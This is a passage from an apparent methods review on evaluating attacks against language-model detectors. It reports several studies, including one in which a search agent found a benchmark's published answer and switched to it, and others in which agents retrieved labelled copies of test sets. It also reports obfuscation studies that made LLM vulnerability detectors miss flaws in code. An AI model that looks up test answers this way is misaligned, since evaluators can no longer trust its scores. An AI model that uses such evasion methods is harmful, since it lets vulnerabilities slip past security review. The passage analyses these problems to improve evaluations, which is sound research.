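In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) took 40 C functions, half of them vulnerable, from Devign, a public data set of vulnerable and safe code. They translated the functions into LLVM IR, a form of code between C and machine instructions, and obfuscated it with four standard techniques, such as adding branches that never run. Three models judged each function three times, and the majority answer counted.

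| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 32 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 80% to 52.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 27 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 67.5% to 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 65% to 60% |

Changes of two or four functions could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT-4o's drop is larger, but nearly all of it comes from one class. Its specificity fell from 75% to 25%, while its sensitivity fell only from 85% to 80%. It ended up giving the same answer for 31 of the 40 functions, and always giving that answer would have scored 50%.

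The paper is inconsistent about whether ChatGPT-4o was calling safe code vulnerable or vulnerable code safe. Its set-up treats vulnerable functions as the positives, so the model was raising false alarms. But its discussion concludes that the models passed vulnerable code as safe, and at one point describes the correctly identified positives as benign functions. The difference matters because an attacker hiding a vulnerability gains nothing from a false alarm.

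The prompts are another possible explanation. Böke and Torka asked about vulnerabilities or "signs of malicious behavior" in every prompt, but they told the model that the code was obfuscated only in the prompt for the obfuscated version. Obfuscation is itself a reason for suspicion, so mentioning it could have caused false alarms whatever the code looked like. They also gave the models the C source before the LLVM versions. If the source was still in the chat, the model didn't have to rely on the obfuscated code.

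Some of the drop in accuracy under attack may also occur because the models no longer recognize code they saw in training, since Devign dates from 2019 and they may have trained on it. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave eight open code models programs with more and more variables renamed, and recorded the largest fall in performance from one step to the next. This fall was 0.4–0.8 on Devign and four similar data sets, but below 0.1 on CVEFixes, another vulnerability data set.

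A high score can mean that a model memorised the code or, as Djiré and colleagues note, that it never learned the underlying skill. They suggest that a low score may come from a model that has seen some items so often in training that it still recognises them after small changes, which would be a case of high r and low k. The size of the drop therefore doesn't establish whether a model remembers the items.

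### Obfuscation that raised detection

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 565 files in four programming languages. GPT-4o rewrote each file in 12 ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Fifteen models then looked for the vulnerability, and a detection counted only if the model named the right type.

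Obfuscation hid some vulnerabilities the models had found and revealed others they had missed. The percentages below are shares of all comparisons between an original file and an obfuscated version.

| Data set | Files | Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-bugs (Solidity) | 128 | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| ReposVul (C++) | 84 | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| PrimeVul (C) | 143 | 8.4% | 7.1% |
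| ReposVul (Python) | 210 | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The net loss is only 1–3 percentage points. Lost recognition can't explain the gains, because a model that recognises a vulnerability would already have found it in the original code. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes misleading cues. Many of the answers that changed, in either direction, may also have been borderline ones that almost any edit would flip. Counting how many answers flip after a trivial edit would give a baseline for judging the obfuscation techniques.

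Virtualisation, which replaces a program with custom instructions and an interpreter that runs them, had a much clearer effect. It reduced DeepSeek-R1's detection rate from 29% to 5% on the C files, but only from 78% to 74% on the Solidity files. A reader can still recover the program's behaviour in principle, but has to work out the custom instructions first. A low score on virtualised code therefore probably reflects a real limit on what the model can analyse, though the experiment did not test for memorisation.

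Li and colleagues also scored the models on a simpler question, whether they reported any vulnerability at all. On the C files, renaming raised the detection rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39% to 80%. But every file in the study was vulnerable, so a model that flagged more files regardless of their content would also score higher. The LLVM study shows how a higher detection rate can mislead. If vulnerable functions are the positives there, Claude Sonnet 4 went from catching 14 of 20 to catching 18, but the number of safe functions it wrongly flagged also rose, from 8 of 20 to 14.

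The language model Llama-3.3-70B scored all the answers in the study and was also one of the 15 models under test. The researchers validated its scoring on 100 cases.

### Planted flaws in chip designs

Recognition is easiest to see in *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which studies a hardware security competition whose organisers plant flaws in an open-source chip design. Anyone can find the flaws without understanding why they are dangerous, by comparing the competition version with the public original.

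The test used 50 flaws and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One detector received only a list of the differences between the two versions. Another received the flawed code and could retrieve parts of the original design, along with descriptions of common hardware weaknesses. The researchers then obfuscated the flawed code by renaming signals, restructuring logic and adding harmless edits. They ran each set-up three times.

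| Detector | Flaws found | Share of reports that were real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| List of differences | 83.3% to 54.3% | 67.2% to 15.5% |
| Code with retrieval | 77.1% to 48.9% | 69.2% to 15.3% |

The right-hand figure is precision, though the paper calls it "accuracy". It fell sharply, mostly because false alarms increased. Assuming one correct report per flaw found, the detector with the list of differences went from about 20 false alarms to about 150.

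Rostami and colleagues take this as proof that the detectors compare versions instead of analysing security. But the detector with the list of differences saw nothing else, so its result can't show what a model would do with the full code. The harmless edits also gave it many more changes to assess. Even a reviewer who understood the changes would raise more false alarms if they misjudged a small fraction of them.

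The fall in flaws found also has more than one possible explanation. If the detector with the list of differences recognised 63% of the flaws purely by comparison, and obfuscation made all of those unrecognisable, the formula gives a fall from 83% to 54% with no harm to the detector's judgement. If it recognised none that way, the same fall is a real loss of 29 points. The obfuscation also deliberately scattered clues relevant to security, which could have made the flaws harder for any reader to find. A detector with no access to the original design, tested before and after obfuscation, would have helped to separate these explanations, but every detector in the study had some access.

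## Search access: when the surrogate looks up the answer

When a surrogate with web search finds the fact-checkers' verdict online, the article counts as recognised in the formula above. Lookups are easier to measure than memory because the software can record every query and page. From those records, a researcher can calculate r (the share of articles recognised) and k (the share of those that the attack makes unrecognisable) instead of guessing them.

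### How the lookup happens

The surrogate reads the article and writes a query, usually from the names and main claim. The search engine returns a list of page titles, addresses and short extracts (snippets). The surrogate then answers, opens a page or writes another query, and it may open many pages and write many queries before it answers.

A surrogate with search access can find the label online. Its search results may include a labeled public copy of the test set or the fact-checkers' own page about the claim. It may also find the article on its original website, with a correction notice that reveals the answer, or news reports from months later, when the truth was widely known.

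The surrogate can find the answer without opening a page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results and found that they answered without opening any page between 2.6% and 76% of the time, depending on the model. A log that lists only opened pages would not show these cases.

Lookups of this kind are common in fact-checking. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on about 6,100 claims, using its six-point scale. With search, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article that the reference label came from in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44%. Search raised GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over the six labels, by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. A model that linked to the article had access to the verdict, though the link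 doesn't prove that the model copied it. Gemini 2.0 Flash with search almost never cited a page, and it scored lower than it did without search. So a researcher can't tell from search access alone whether a surrogate looks up labels.

In another test, DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with the verdict, and the best F1 score rose to 0.90. They recommend such curated context for automated fact-checking. It makes sense for a service that tells readers whether someone has already checked a claim, but in an attack evaluation it would give the surrogate the reference label.

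### Why rewording may not break the lookup

A reworded article may be harder to look up. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested this with tweets that repeat claims fact-checkers have already examined. They edited the tweets in several ways and measured how high retrieval programs still ranked the matching fact-check.

Rewriting by GPT-4o made almost no difference. Even the heaviest rewrites lowered the score of BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, by only 0.2 points, and some other programs scored higher on the rewrites than on the originals. Typos lowered BM25's score by about 15 points, and replacing all the names lowered it by 12. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a retrieval program built on a large language model, lost no more than 3 points under any of the edits. The programs searched a fixed collection of fact-checks, which is easier than searching the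 whole web.

A surrogate can also undo the rewording, because it writes its own queries. *SUCEA* (2025) does this deliberately for claims written to defeat retrieval. It splits each claim into parts, runs a first search, has a language model rephrase each part using the results, and searches again.

Retrieval fails if the wording changes enough. In *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025), GPT-4.1 paraphrased correct answers, keeping their meaning but making them look as unlike the question as possible. Two retrieval models then chose the correct answer for only about 30% of the questions they had previously got right. The experiment reworded the documents rather than the queries, so it is only indirect evidence about searches that use reworded articles as queries.

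The reworded articles in the fake-news case presumably keep most of the names they mention, so the surrogate can probably still find the verdict. If so, k is low and the evaluation understates the attack's effect. An attack that replaces names with vague descriptions may cause many lookups to fail, and could then look more damaging than it is.

### How often agents find labelled copies

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often search agents find the answers to well-known test questions in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and two other sets, SimpleQA and GPQA. They then checked the logs for pages with the test's name in the address on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data sets.

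The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2–4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the published one and switched to it.

Agents scored higher on the affected HLE questions than on the rest, but the affected questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the agents on those questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that figure is in percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is only about half a point.

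The true share of affected questions could be higher or lower. The check covers only Hugging Face, so it misses copies on blogs, in papers and elsewhere. It can also flag unrelated pages, because for HLE it looks for the letters "hle" anywhere in the address, and "athlete" contains them. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

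Turning search off made far more difference than blocking one site. Sonar Deep Research, one of the three agents, scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it. Some of that gain may come from other leaks, but a lot of it could come from legitimate research. GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, so some tests are much less sensitive to search than others.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer agents on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online. They counted a leak only if the agent's query or page address pointed to benchmark material and a language model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. They then blocked those routes to the material.

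| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% to 46.5% | 63.4% to 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% to 62.2% | 68.6% to 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% to 75.4% | 70.2% to 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% to 76.2% | 64.2% to 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% to 51.9% | 71.3% to 70.8% |

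The overall fall in accuracy is roughly the share of runs with a leak multiplied by the fall on those runs. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of runs had a leak and accuracy on those runs fell by 45 points, so overall accuracy fell by about 5.1 points. Apodex-mini had more leaks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its accuracy fell less because it could answer most of the affected questions without a leak. Some of the fall may also have come from the filters blocking GitHub repositories, which can hold legitimate evidence.

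### Three types of leakage

Some suspicious pages do not contain the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of leakage and build a detector for each.

| Type | What the agent retrieves | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result whose address points to a test set or exam site | A list of address patterns |
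| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that looks for both |

The answer-leak detector was compared with human judgments. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real. On part of another set, Medbullets, its precision was 100% and its recall 83.3%. But it flagged only 10 search steps in all of Medbullets, so the recall figure is based on at most 12 real leaks. The address patterns probably cause many false alarms, because they include general words such as "test" and "question".

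Wang and colleagues ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical and biological questions. It retrieved an explicit answer for 24% of the MedMCQA questions, which come from old Indian entrance exams that many websites reproduce. It did so for only three of the 149 questions in a set from HLE.

They conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions with no metadata leakage. Explicit answers can't account for the whole gap, because even if the agent would have got all three leaked questions wrong without help, its score would have fallen by only 2 points.

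The comparison also assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, although leaks were not assigned at random. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored 4–5 points lower on questions with metadata leakage, probably because it searches longer on hard questions and so encounters more suspicious addresses. Some of the groups are also tiny. The 100% accuracy on HLE questions with answer leaks comes from two groups, one with a single question and the other with two.

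Comparing the agent's answers before and after a leak avoids some of these problems, because the question stays the same. On MedMCQA, the agent's answer was correct 19% of the time at the step when it retrieved an explicit answer, and 79% of the time one step later. When only metadata leaked, accuracy fell from 28% to 17%. These figures are rough because they count a missing answer as wrong, but the contrast is large. Researchers using a surrogate should therefore count the verdicts that reached the model, not just its visits to suspicious sites.

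Benign accuracy can hardly change even when lookups are frequent. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. In an attack evaluation, such lookups could keep accuracy high even if the attack had seriously damaged the model's judgement.

Limiting the agent to reputable sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which draws on curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no answer leaks on the same MedQA questions. But on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is made from PubMed abstracts, it had leaks on 65 by one count in the paper and 78 by another.

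### Evidence from after the claim

A page can also reveal the label just by being too recent. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In May 2021 it allowed them again, because the theory had begun to attract serious attention. A model that reads the 2021 coverage has evidence that no filter could have had in April 2020.

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how much such evidence helps. They took 2,513 true or false claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking data set that supplies web evidence for each claim, and removed pages from fact-checking sites. They then tried to date the remaining pages using URLs, metadata or copies in a web archive. Qwen3-14B, an open model, judged each claim twice, once with the five most relevant pieces of evidence of any date and once with only point-in-time evidence, meaning documents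 that existed when the claim appeared.

| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | Evidence of any date | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dated earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some dated earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

For more than half the claims, the researchers found no evidence they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the point-in-time run. The 9-point gain therefore combines the benefit of later evidence with the benefit of having any evidence at all. When the model had no evidence for any claim, its accuracy was 75.3%. It probably answered some of these claims from memory, since hiding the names in them changed its answers.

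The 3.1-point gain is a better estimate of the effect of hindsight, but Lu and Setiawan describe it as an upper bound. Their point-in-time rule also excludes pages with no usable date, many of which may have existed before the claim. Only 8% of the evidence in the any-date run had a reliable date after the claim, and another 60% had no date that could show whether it came before or after.

On a second data set of numerical claims, QuanTemp++, accuracy changed by only 0.05 points, but the two runs were nearly identical. About 91% of the evidence met the point-in-time rule, and 70% of claims had the same five pieces in both runs. The result therefore doesn't rule out inflation from later evidence. The size of that inflation depends on how much later evidence the search returns, so a researcher has to measure it for each data set.

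### Why a date filter isn't enough

Many search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents hindsight, using about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes are now known. For each question, they set the filter to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome. On 134 pages that people also rated, its ratings matched theirs 76% of the time, and most disagreements were small.

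| At least one page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a major leak | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
| Gives the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

These figures count an article if even one page in 100 contains a leak, so they overstate how often a surrogate that reads five pages per article would encounter one.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affect accuracy by having gpt-oss-120b forecast the outcomes of 93 questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 both with no pages and with leak-free pages, but 0.11 with pages containing major leaks.

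All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The same model rated the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. Still, the leak-free pages gave no benefit, so retrieval appeared useful on these questions only because of the leaks.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

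- **Updated pages.** A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. It passed a filter set to 2021.
- **Related content.** A 2016 article was itself harmless, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had broken out by 2024.
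- **Wrong dates.** A page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

Older cutoffs leak more, presumably because website owners have had more time to change the pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after a 2021 cutoff, compared with 27% for a 2025 cutoff.

The ranking of search results can leak later information even if every page is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a 2018 cutoff, and the top results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. They suspect that search engines rank old pages by what people find important now. Deleting pages that contain later information doesn't fix the ranking. It can also remove evidence that could have misled the model at the time, because a page may have contained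 misleading information before its owner updated it.

### A procedure for the fake-news case

The specification given earlier bans search, so the surrogate can't look up the answer. But if the website's filter searches the web, a surrogate without search is a poor stand-in for it. In that case, the researcher can have the surrogate label every article three times: with no search, with a frozen collection of dated pages, and with live search.

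The run without search shows what the surrogate can do from the text and from memory. Memory matters in runs with search too, since search agents may be "just verifying what they already know", as the subtitle of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests. The frozen collection comes closest to the information a filter could have had on the day an article appeared. The run with live search shows how much lookups and hindsight add.

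To build the frozen collection, the researcher saves copies of pages that were archived before each article's publication date. When a page had no date of its own, Lu and Setiawan kept only copies archived before that date, because a later copy doesn't show whether the page existed by then. Saving the archived text also keeps out later updates. Fact-checkers usually publish their verdict after the article appears, so the date rule removes most verdicts. A verdict on an older version of the same hoax can stay, because the filter could have found it too. The researcher should search with queries from both the original and the reworded articles, so that the collection doesn't favour either version.

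The surrogate also needs a program to search the collection. Paleka and colleagues suggest TF-IDF, which ranks pages by the words they share with the query and so brings in no later knowledge. It may find less than a modern search engine, which affects the results. On *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with a stronger retrieval program. The researcher should use the same program for both versions of every article and name it in the report.

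Each article now needs six labels, one for each version under each condition. The researcher starts a new conversation for every label, so that the surrogate can't reuse what it found for the other version. Both live-search runs should happen at the same time, because the web changes.

The search log should contain every query, every result with its snippet, and the text of every page as the surrogate received it. Some commercial agents reveal only the pages they visited, so a search tool that the researcher controls is better. A program can flag pages that repeat the article's wording or come from a fact-checking site, and a language model can check whether they state the verdict. People should then read a sample of both flagged and unflagged pages, because reading only the flagged ones can't reveal how many lookups were missed.

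Suppose that the 100 articles give the following invented results.

| Condition | Originals labelled correctly | Reworded articles labelled correctly | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 72 | 48 | 24 points |
| Frozen collection | 80 | 58 | 22 points |
| Live search | 89 | 75 | 14 points |

With live search, the surrogate looks better and the attack looks weaker. The logs for the live runs show why.

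| Did the surrogate find the verdict? | Articles | Originals correct | Reworded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| For both versions | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| For the original only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| For neither | 55 | 44 | 32 |

The surrogate looked up 45 of the 100 originals, so r is 0.45. Rewording made five of those lookups fail, so k is 5/45, or about 0.11.

It is better to compare the same 45 articles across conditions than to discard them. Fact-checkers may write more about some kinds of story than others, so the remaining 55 may not be typical. Suppose that with the frozen collection, the surrogate labelled 36 of the 45 originals and 26 of their reworded versions correctly, and that with live search it labelled 45 and 43 correctly. Live search added 9 correct labels before the attack and 17 after it, so it hid 8 points of the attack's effect, accounting for the whole difference between the drops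 of 22 and 14 points.

Live search may also help for legitimate reasons, such as better ranking. The researcher can isolate the effect of the verdicts by running the 45 articles again with live search and blocking the flagged pages, as Han and colleagues and Pang and colleagues did. The block has to cover snippets as well as opened pages, and the researcher has to check the new logs in the same way, because the surrogate may find the verdict on another site. Some labels will also change by chance from one run to the next. Labelling a sample of articles twice under identical conditions shows how often this happens. A difference between conditions is weak evidence of an effect unless it is clearly larger than this chance variation.

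## Memory: when the surrogate has seen the items in training

Turning off web search stops a surrogate from looking up answers, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training, which can be a lot. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without any tools on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. Given four attempts at each question, the models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly.

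A model can remember three different things about a news item. Take a claim from 2020 that the rapper Kanye West was running for US president:

- **The wording.** The model can continue the article from its opening sentences. This doesn't give away the label, though it may reveal where the article appeared.
- **The label.** The model recalls that a fact-checking site rated the claim true.
- **The outcome.** The model knows from later news that West did run. It may never have seen the article or the fact-check.

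Rewording every sentence of an article probably stops the model from recognising the text, but the people and the claim stay the same, so the model can still recall the verdict or the outcome. In the formula given earlier, k (the share of recognised articles that the attack makes unrecognisable) is therefore high when the model remembers the wording and low when it remembers the outcome. A model that remembers outcomes is likely to make an attack look weaker than it is.

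Some remembered knowledge is legitimate for a surrogate to use. When a website's filter judges a new article, it can use information about who the president is, but it can't have information about how the reported events will turn out.

### Masking the names

Lu and Setiawan tested whether models remember outcomes, in addition to measuring the effect of later evidence. They used 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, 819 true and 1,735 false, each containing at least one detail such as a name, place or date. Qwen3-14B labelled every claim without evidence. A program then replaced those details with placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]", and the model labelled the claims again.

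| | Original claims | Masked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Recall on true claims | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Recall on false claims | 0.846 | 0.937 |

Accuracy barely changed, although the model had almost stopped labelling true claims correctly. It got about 238 fewer true claims right but about 158 more false claims right, because it answered "false" more often. The net loss was 80 claims out of 2,554. The model did no better on the masked claims than it would have by always answering "false", which would have scored 0.679. If half the claims had been true, the same changes in recall would have reduced accuracy from 63% to 53%.

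When the Kanye West claim was masked, the model went from completely confident that it was true to completely confident that it was false. But masking reduced the claim to some person running for president of some country, which nobody could check. As with the renamed computer code earlier, the change could come from the missing information or from the model no longer recognizing a claim it had seen in training.

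To separate the two, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training data ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It can't remember the outcomes, so any drop in its recall should come from lost information alone. In fact its recall on true claims rose, from 0.394 to 0.686. They subtracted its change from Qwen's to get a difference-in-differences:

(0.421 − 0.131) − (0.394 − 0.686) = 0.290 + 0.292 = 0.582.

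The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.533 to 0.630, but half of the estimate comes from a 29-point rise in the recall of GPT-2-XL, the older model. Treating the whole estimate as memory assumes that Qwen's recall would have risen by the same amount if it had remembered nothing. That assumption has little support, because masking shifted GPT-2-XL towards "true" whatever the claim said, while Qwen shifted towards "false".

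GPT-2-XL is also a weak control. Its accuracy on the original claims was 0.606, below the 0.679 it would have scored by always answering "false". The published figures imply that it called 39% of the true claims true, and 29% of the false ones. Since it could barely tell true claims from false ones, it had almost none of that ability to lose, and its results can't show how much a capable model would lose from missing information.

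Lu and Setiawan also checked whether masking just made Qwen more likely to label any claim false. That should lower its confidence that a claim was true by about the same amount for true and false claims. Its confidence fell by 0.279 on true claims and by 0.089 on false ones, a difference of 0.190. The difference was 0.175 for phi-4, a second recent model, and 0.009 for GPT-2-XL.

This check is more convincing, but it measures only how much worse each model became at separating true claims from false ones, and GPT-2-XL again had little of that ability to lose. It doesn't show whether the names had supplied a remembered outcome or useful background. The experiment does show that Qwen needed names and similar details to recognise true claims, and that this didn't show in its overall accuracy. Memory of the news from 2020 is the most likely reason in cases such as the Kanye West claim, but the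 control is too weak to support Lu and Setiawan's conclusion that memory explains most of the drop.

### A better control for masking

A better control is to test the same model on texts written after its training. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of earnings calls and estimate the chance of a credit downgrade within a year. The calls and the downgrades came after the model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes, but masking the transcripts still made its predictions worse.

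Wu and colleagues illustrate the reason with an announcement of 10,000 job cuts. At a struggling retailer, the cuts suggest deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology company they may suggest good cost control. Without the names and numbers, the two announcements look the same.

A researcher can therefore mask the names in both old items, which the model may have memorized, and new items, which it can't have. If masking lowers accuracy more on the old items, the extra drop is an estimate of how much memory contributed to accuracy. This assumes that names are equally informative in both sets. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of masking varies considerably between benchmarks, so the old and new items should be of the same kind.

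Masking also has to be thorough. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) gives each name the same code wherever it appears, and requires the researcher to list other details that could reveal the name. The masked and unmasked versions go to the model in separate sessions. *SocietyBench* (2026) shifts all the dates in a story by the same amount, which hides when it happened but keeps the gaps between events. To find out whether names or dates trigger the memory, a researcher can copy *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of stock-trading agents that masks the names, the dates, both, or neither.

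### Fictional names

Another option is to replace real names with invented ones, so that the text still reads naturally. Xu, Jin and colleagues do this in *LiveFact* (2026), for a fake-news test built from November 2025 news. For example, "Trump" becomes "Wannetta" in both the claim and the evidence supplied with it. They measure how far accuracy falls and how many answers change, then multiply the two to get a contamination score, which is high only if both are large.

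Researchers checked the method by deliberately training models on the test items and their answers. One Qwen3 model's accuracy on the original items rose from 77.00% to 99.89%. After this training, its accuracy was 84.77% on versions of the items with fictional names, and its contamination score had risen from 0.08 to 5.18.

The swap clearly detected the planted memory but removed only about two thirds of the 23-point gain. The rest may be general skill from the extra training, as Xu and colleagues suggest, or the model may still have recognised some stories by their structure. A small drop after a name swap therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorised nothing.

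This test suits only surrogates that receive evidence, because a claim that "Wannetta" signed a bill is about a person who doesn't exist. A model can still work out from matching evidence whether the claim is true, but without that evidence the labels "true" and "false" are meaningless.

### Items published after training

Testing the surrogate on newer items seems simpler, because a model can't have memorised an article published after its training ended. *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) collected 596 items, 342 real and 254 fake, that a Chinese rumour-checking site published between January and April 2025. GPT-4o labelled 74.5% correctly, compared with 67.1% on Weibo21, an older Chinese data set.

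Memory may still have played a part in the Weibo21 score, because the new items may have been easier. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that GPT-4o correctly identified about 65% of the new fakes and 69% of the old ones, but recognised about 82% of the new real items as real, compared with 65% of the old ones. The whole gain therefore came from real news, which may have been easier to recognise as real on an official site than on social media.

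Han, Zheng and Tang also checked by hand that none of the fake items appeared word for word in public sources before June 2024, which they give as GPT-4o's cutoff. That check covers remembered wording, but it wouldn't detect an old rumour that had come back in new words.

Two other studies of GPT-4o found opposite changes in accuracy between older and newer claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports 72.57% accuracy on claims from before the model's cutoff and 80.45% on claims from after it. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports 70.07% on older claims and 48.74% on newer ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of memory, because the older and newer claims may differ in other ways.

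A new claim can also be about an old fact. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could use earlier information, sometimes by combining several facts, to settle some claims from fact-checks published after their cutoff. In a test of memory, the answer therefore has to depend on something that happened after the cutoff.

Even on articles published after its training, a surrogate's accuracy won't fall to zero if there are only two possible answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws that changed after the models were trained. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, although none of its legal reasoning was correct. Researchers should compare a surrogate's score on new articles with the score it would get by guessing or by always choosing the more common class.

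### Why a stated cutoff isn't enough

To choose new items, the researcher has to know when the model's training data ends. To test for this date, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions in *LLMLagBench* about news events from 2021 to 2025, with answers nobody could have known beforehand. They then used a statistical program to look for dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped.

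| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Dates of sudden drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 and April 2022 |

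GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most worrying case for a test of memory, because its second drop suggests that it had learned some news from the seven months after its stated cutoff. Articles from those months couldn't safely be treated as new. gpt-oss-120b had learned little about events after September 2023, so articles from early 2024 may not work as old items in a test of its memory, even though they predate its stated cutoff.

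A model's training data may cover events later than the date at which its performance drops. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, but Pęzik and colleagues point out that developers may train models to refuse questions about recent events. A model that refuses to discuss an event could still draw on training data about it when choosing between "real" and "fake".

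The release date is a safer boundary, though less so for closed models, because the provider may update them. The researcher should use articles published after the release of the exact version under test, and ask that version about recent news to see how recent its knowledge is.

### Matching old and new items

*LiveBrowseComp* took more care than most studies to make its new questions as hard as the old ones from BrowseComp. Its 335 questions depend on facts from the 90 days before the test was built. Reviewers looked for older pages that would answer each question, and discarded the question if older pages could replace all the recent ones. Before writing questions, the writers practised on ten from BrowseComp to learn the intended difficulty. People who hadn't written any of the questions then tried both sets using web search, and solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the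 new ones.

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. The questions avoid well-known events, so the scores may be low partly because the events are obscure, not only because they are recent. According to the study's summary, scores with search were 25–40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but the drops in its main results range from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. Since people found the two sets about equally hard, much of the drop is plausibly because the models could not answer the new questions from memory.

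The score without tools doesn't measure how much memory contributes to a score with search. In a further experiment, the researchers removed all the supporting documents from the collection the models could search. The models' average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. Unhelpful results had evidently kept them from giving answers they would otherwise have recalled. In the fake-news case, a surrogate might likewise do worse with a frozen collection of pages than without search, even though its memory is the same in both runs.

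The researcher can match old and new articles by taking them from the same fact-checking site, with the same topics, lengths and share of fakes. People who don't know the stories then label a sample from both sets under the same time limit. They shouldn't use the web, because the old stories have more coverage and their verdicts are easier to find. If the people do equally well on both sets, a gap in the surrogate's accuracy is more likely to come from memory.

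An older language model can provide a further check if its training ended before either set appeared. Any gap between its accuracy on the two sets reflects a difference in difficulty, but only if the model does clearly better than guessing, which GPT-2-XL would not.

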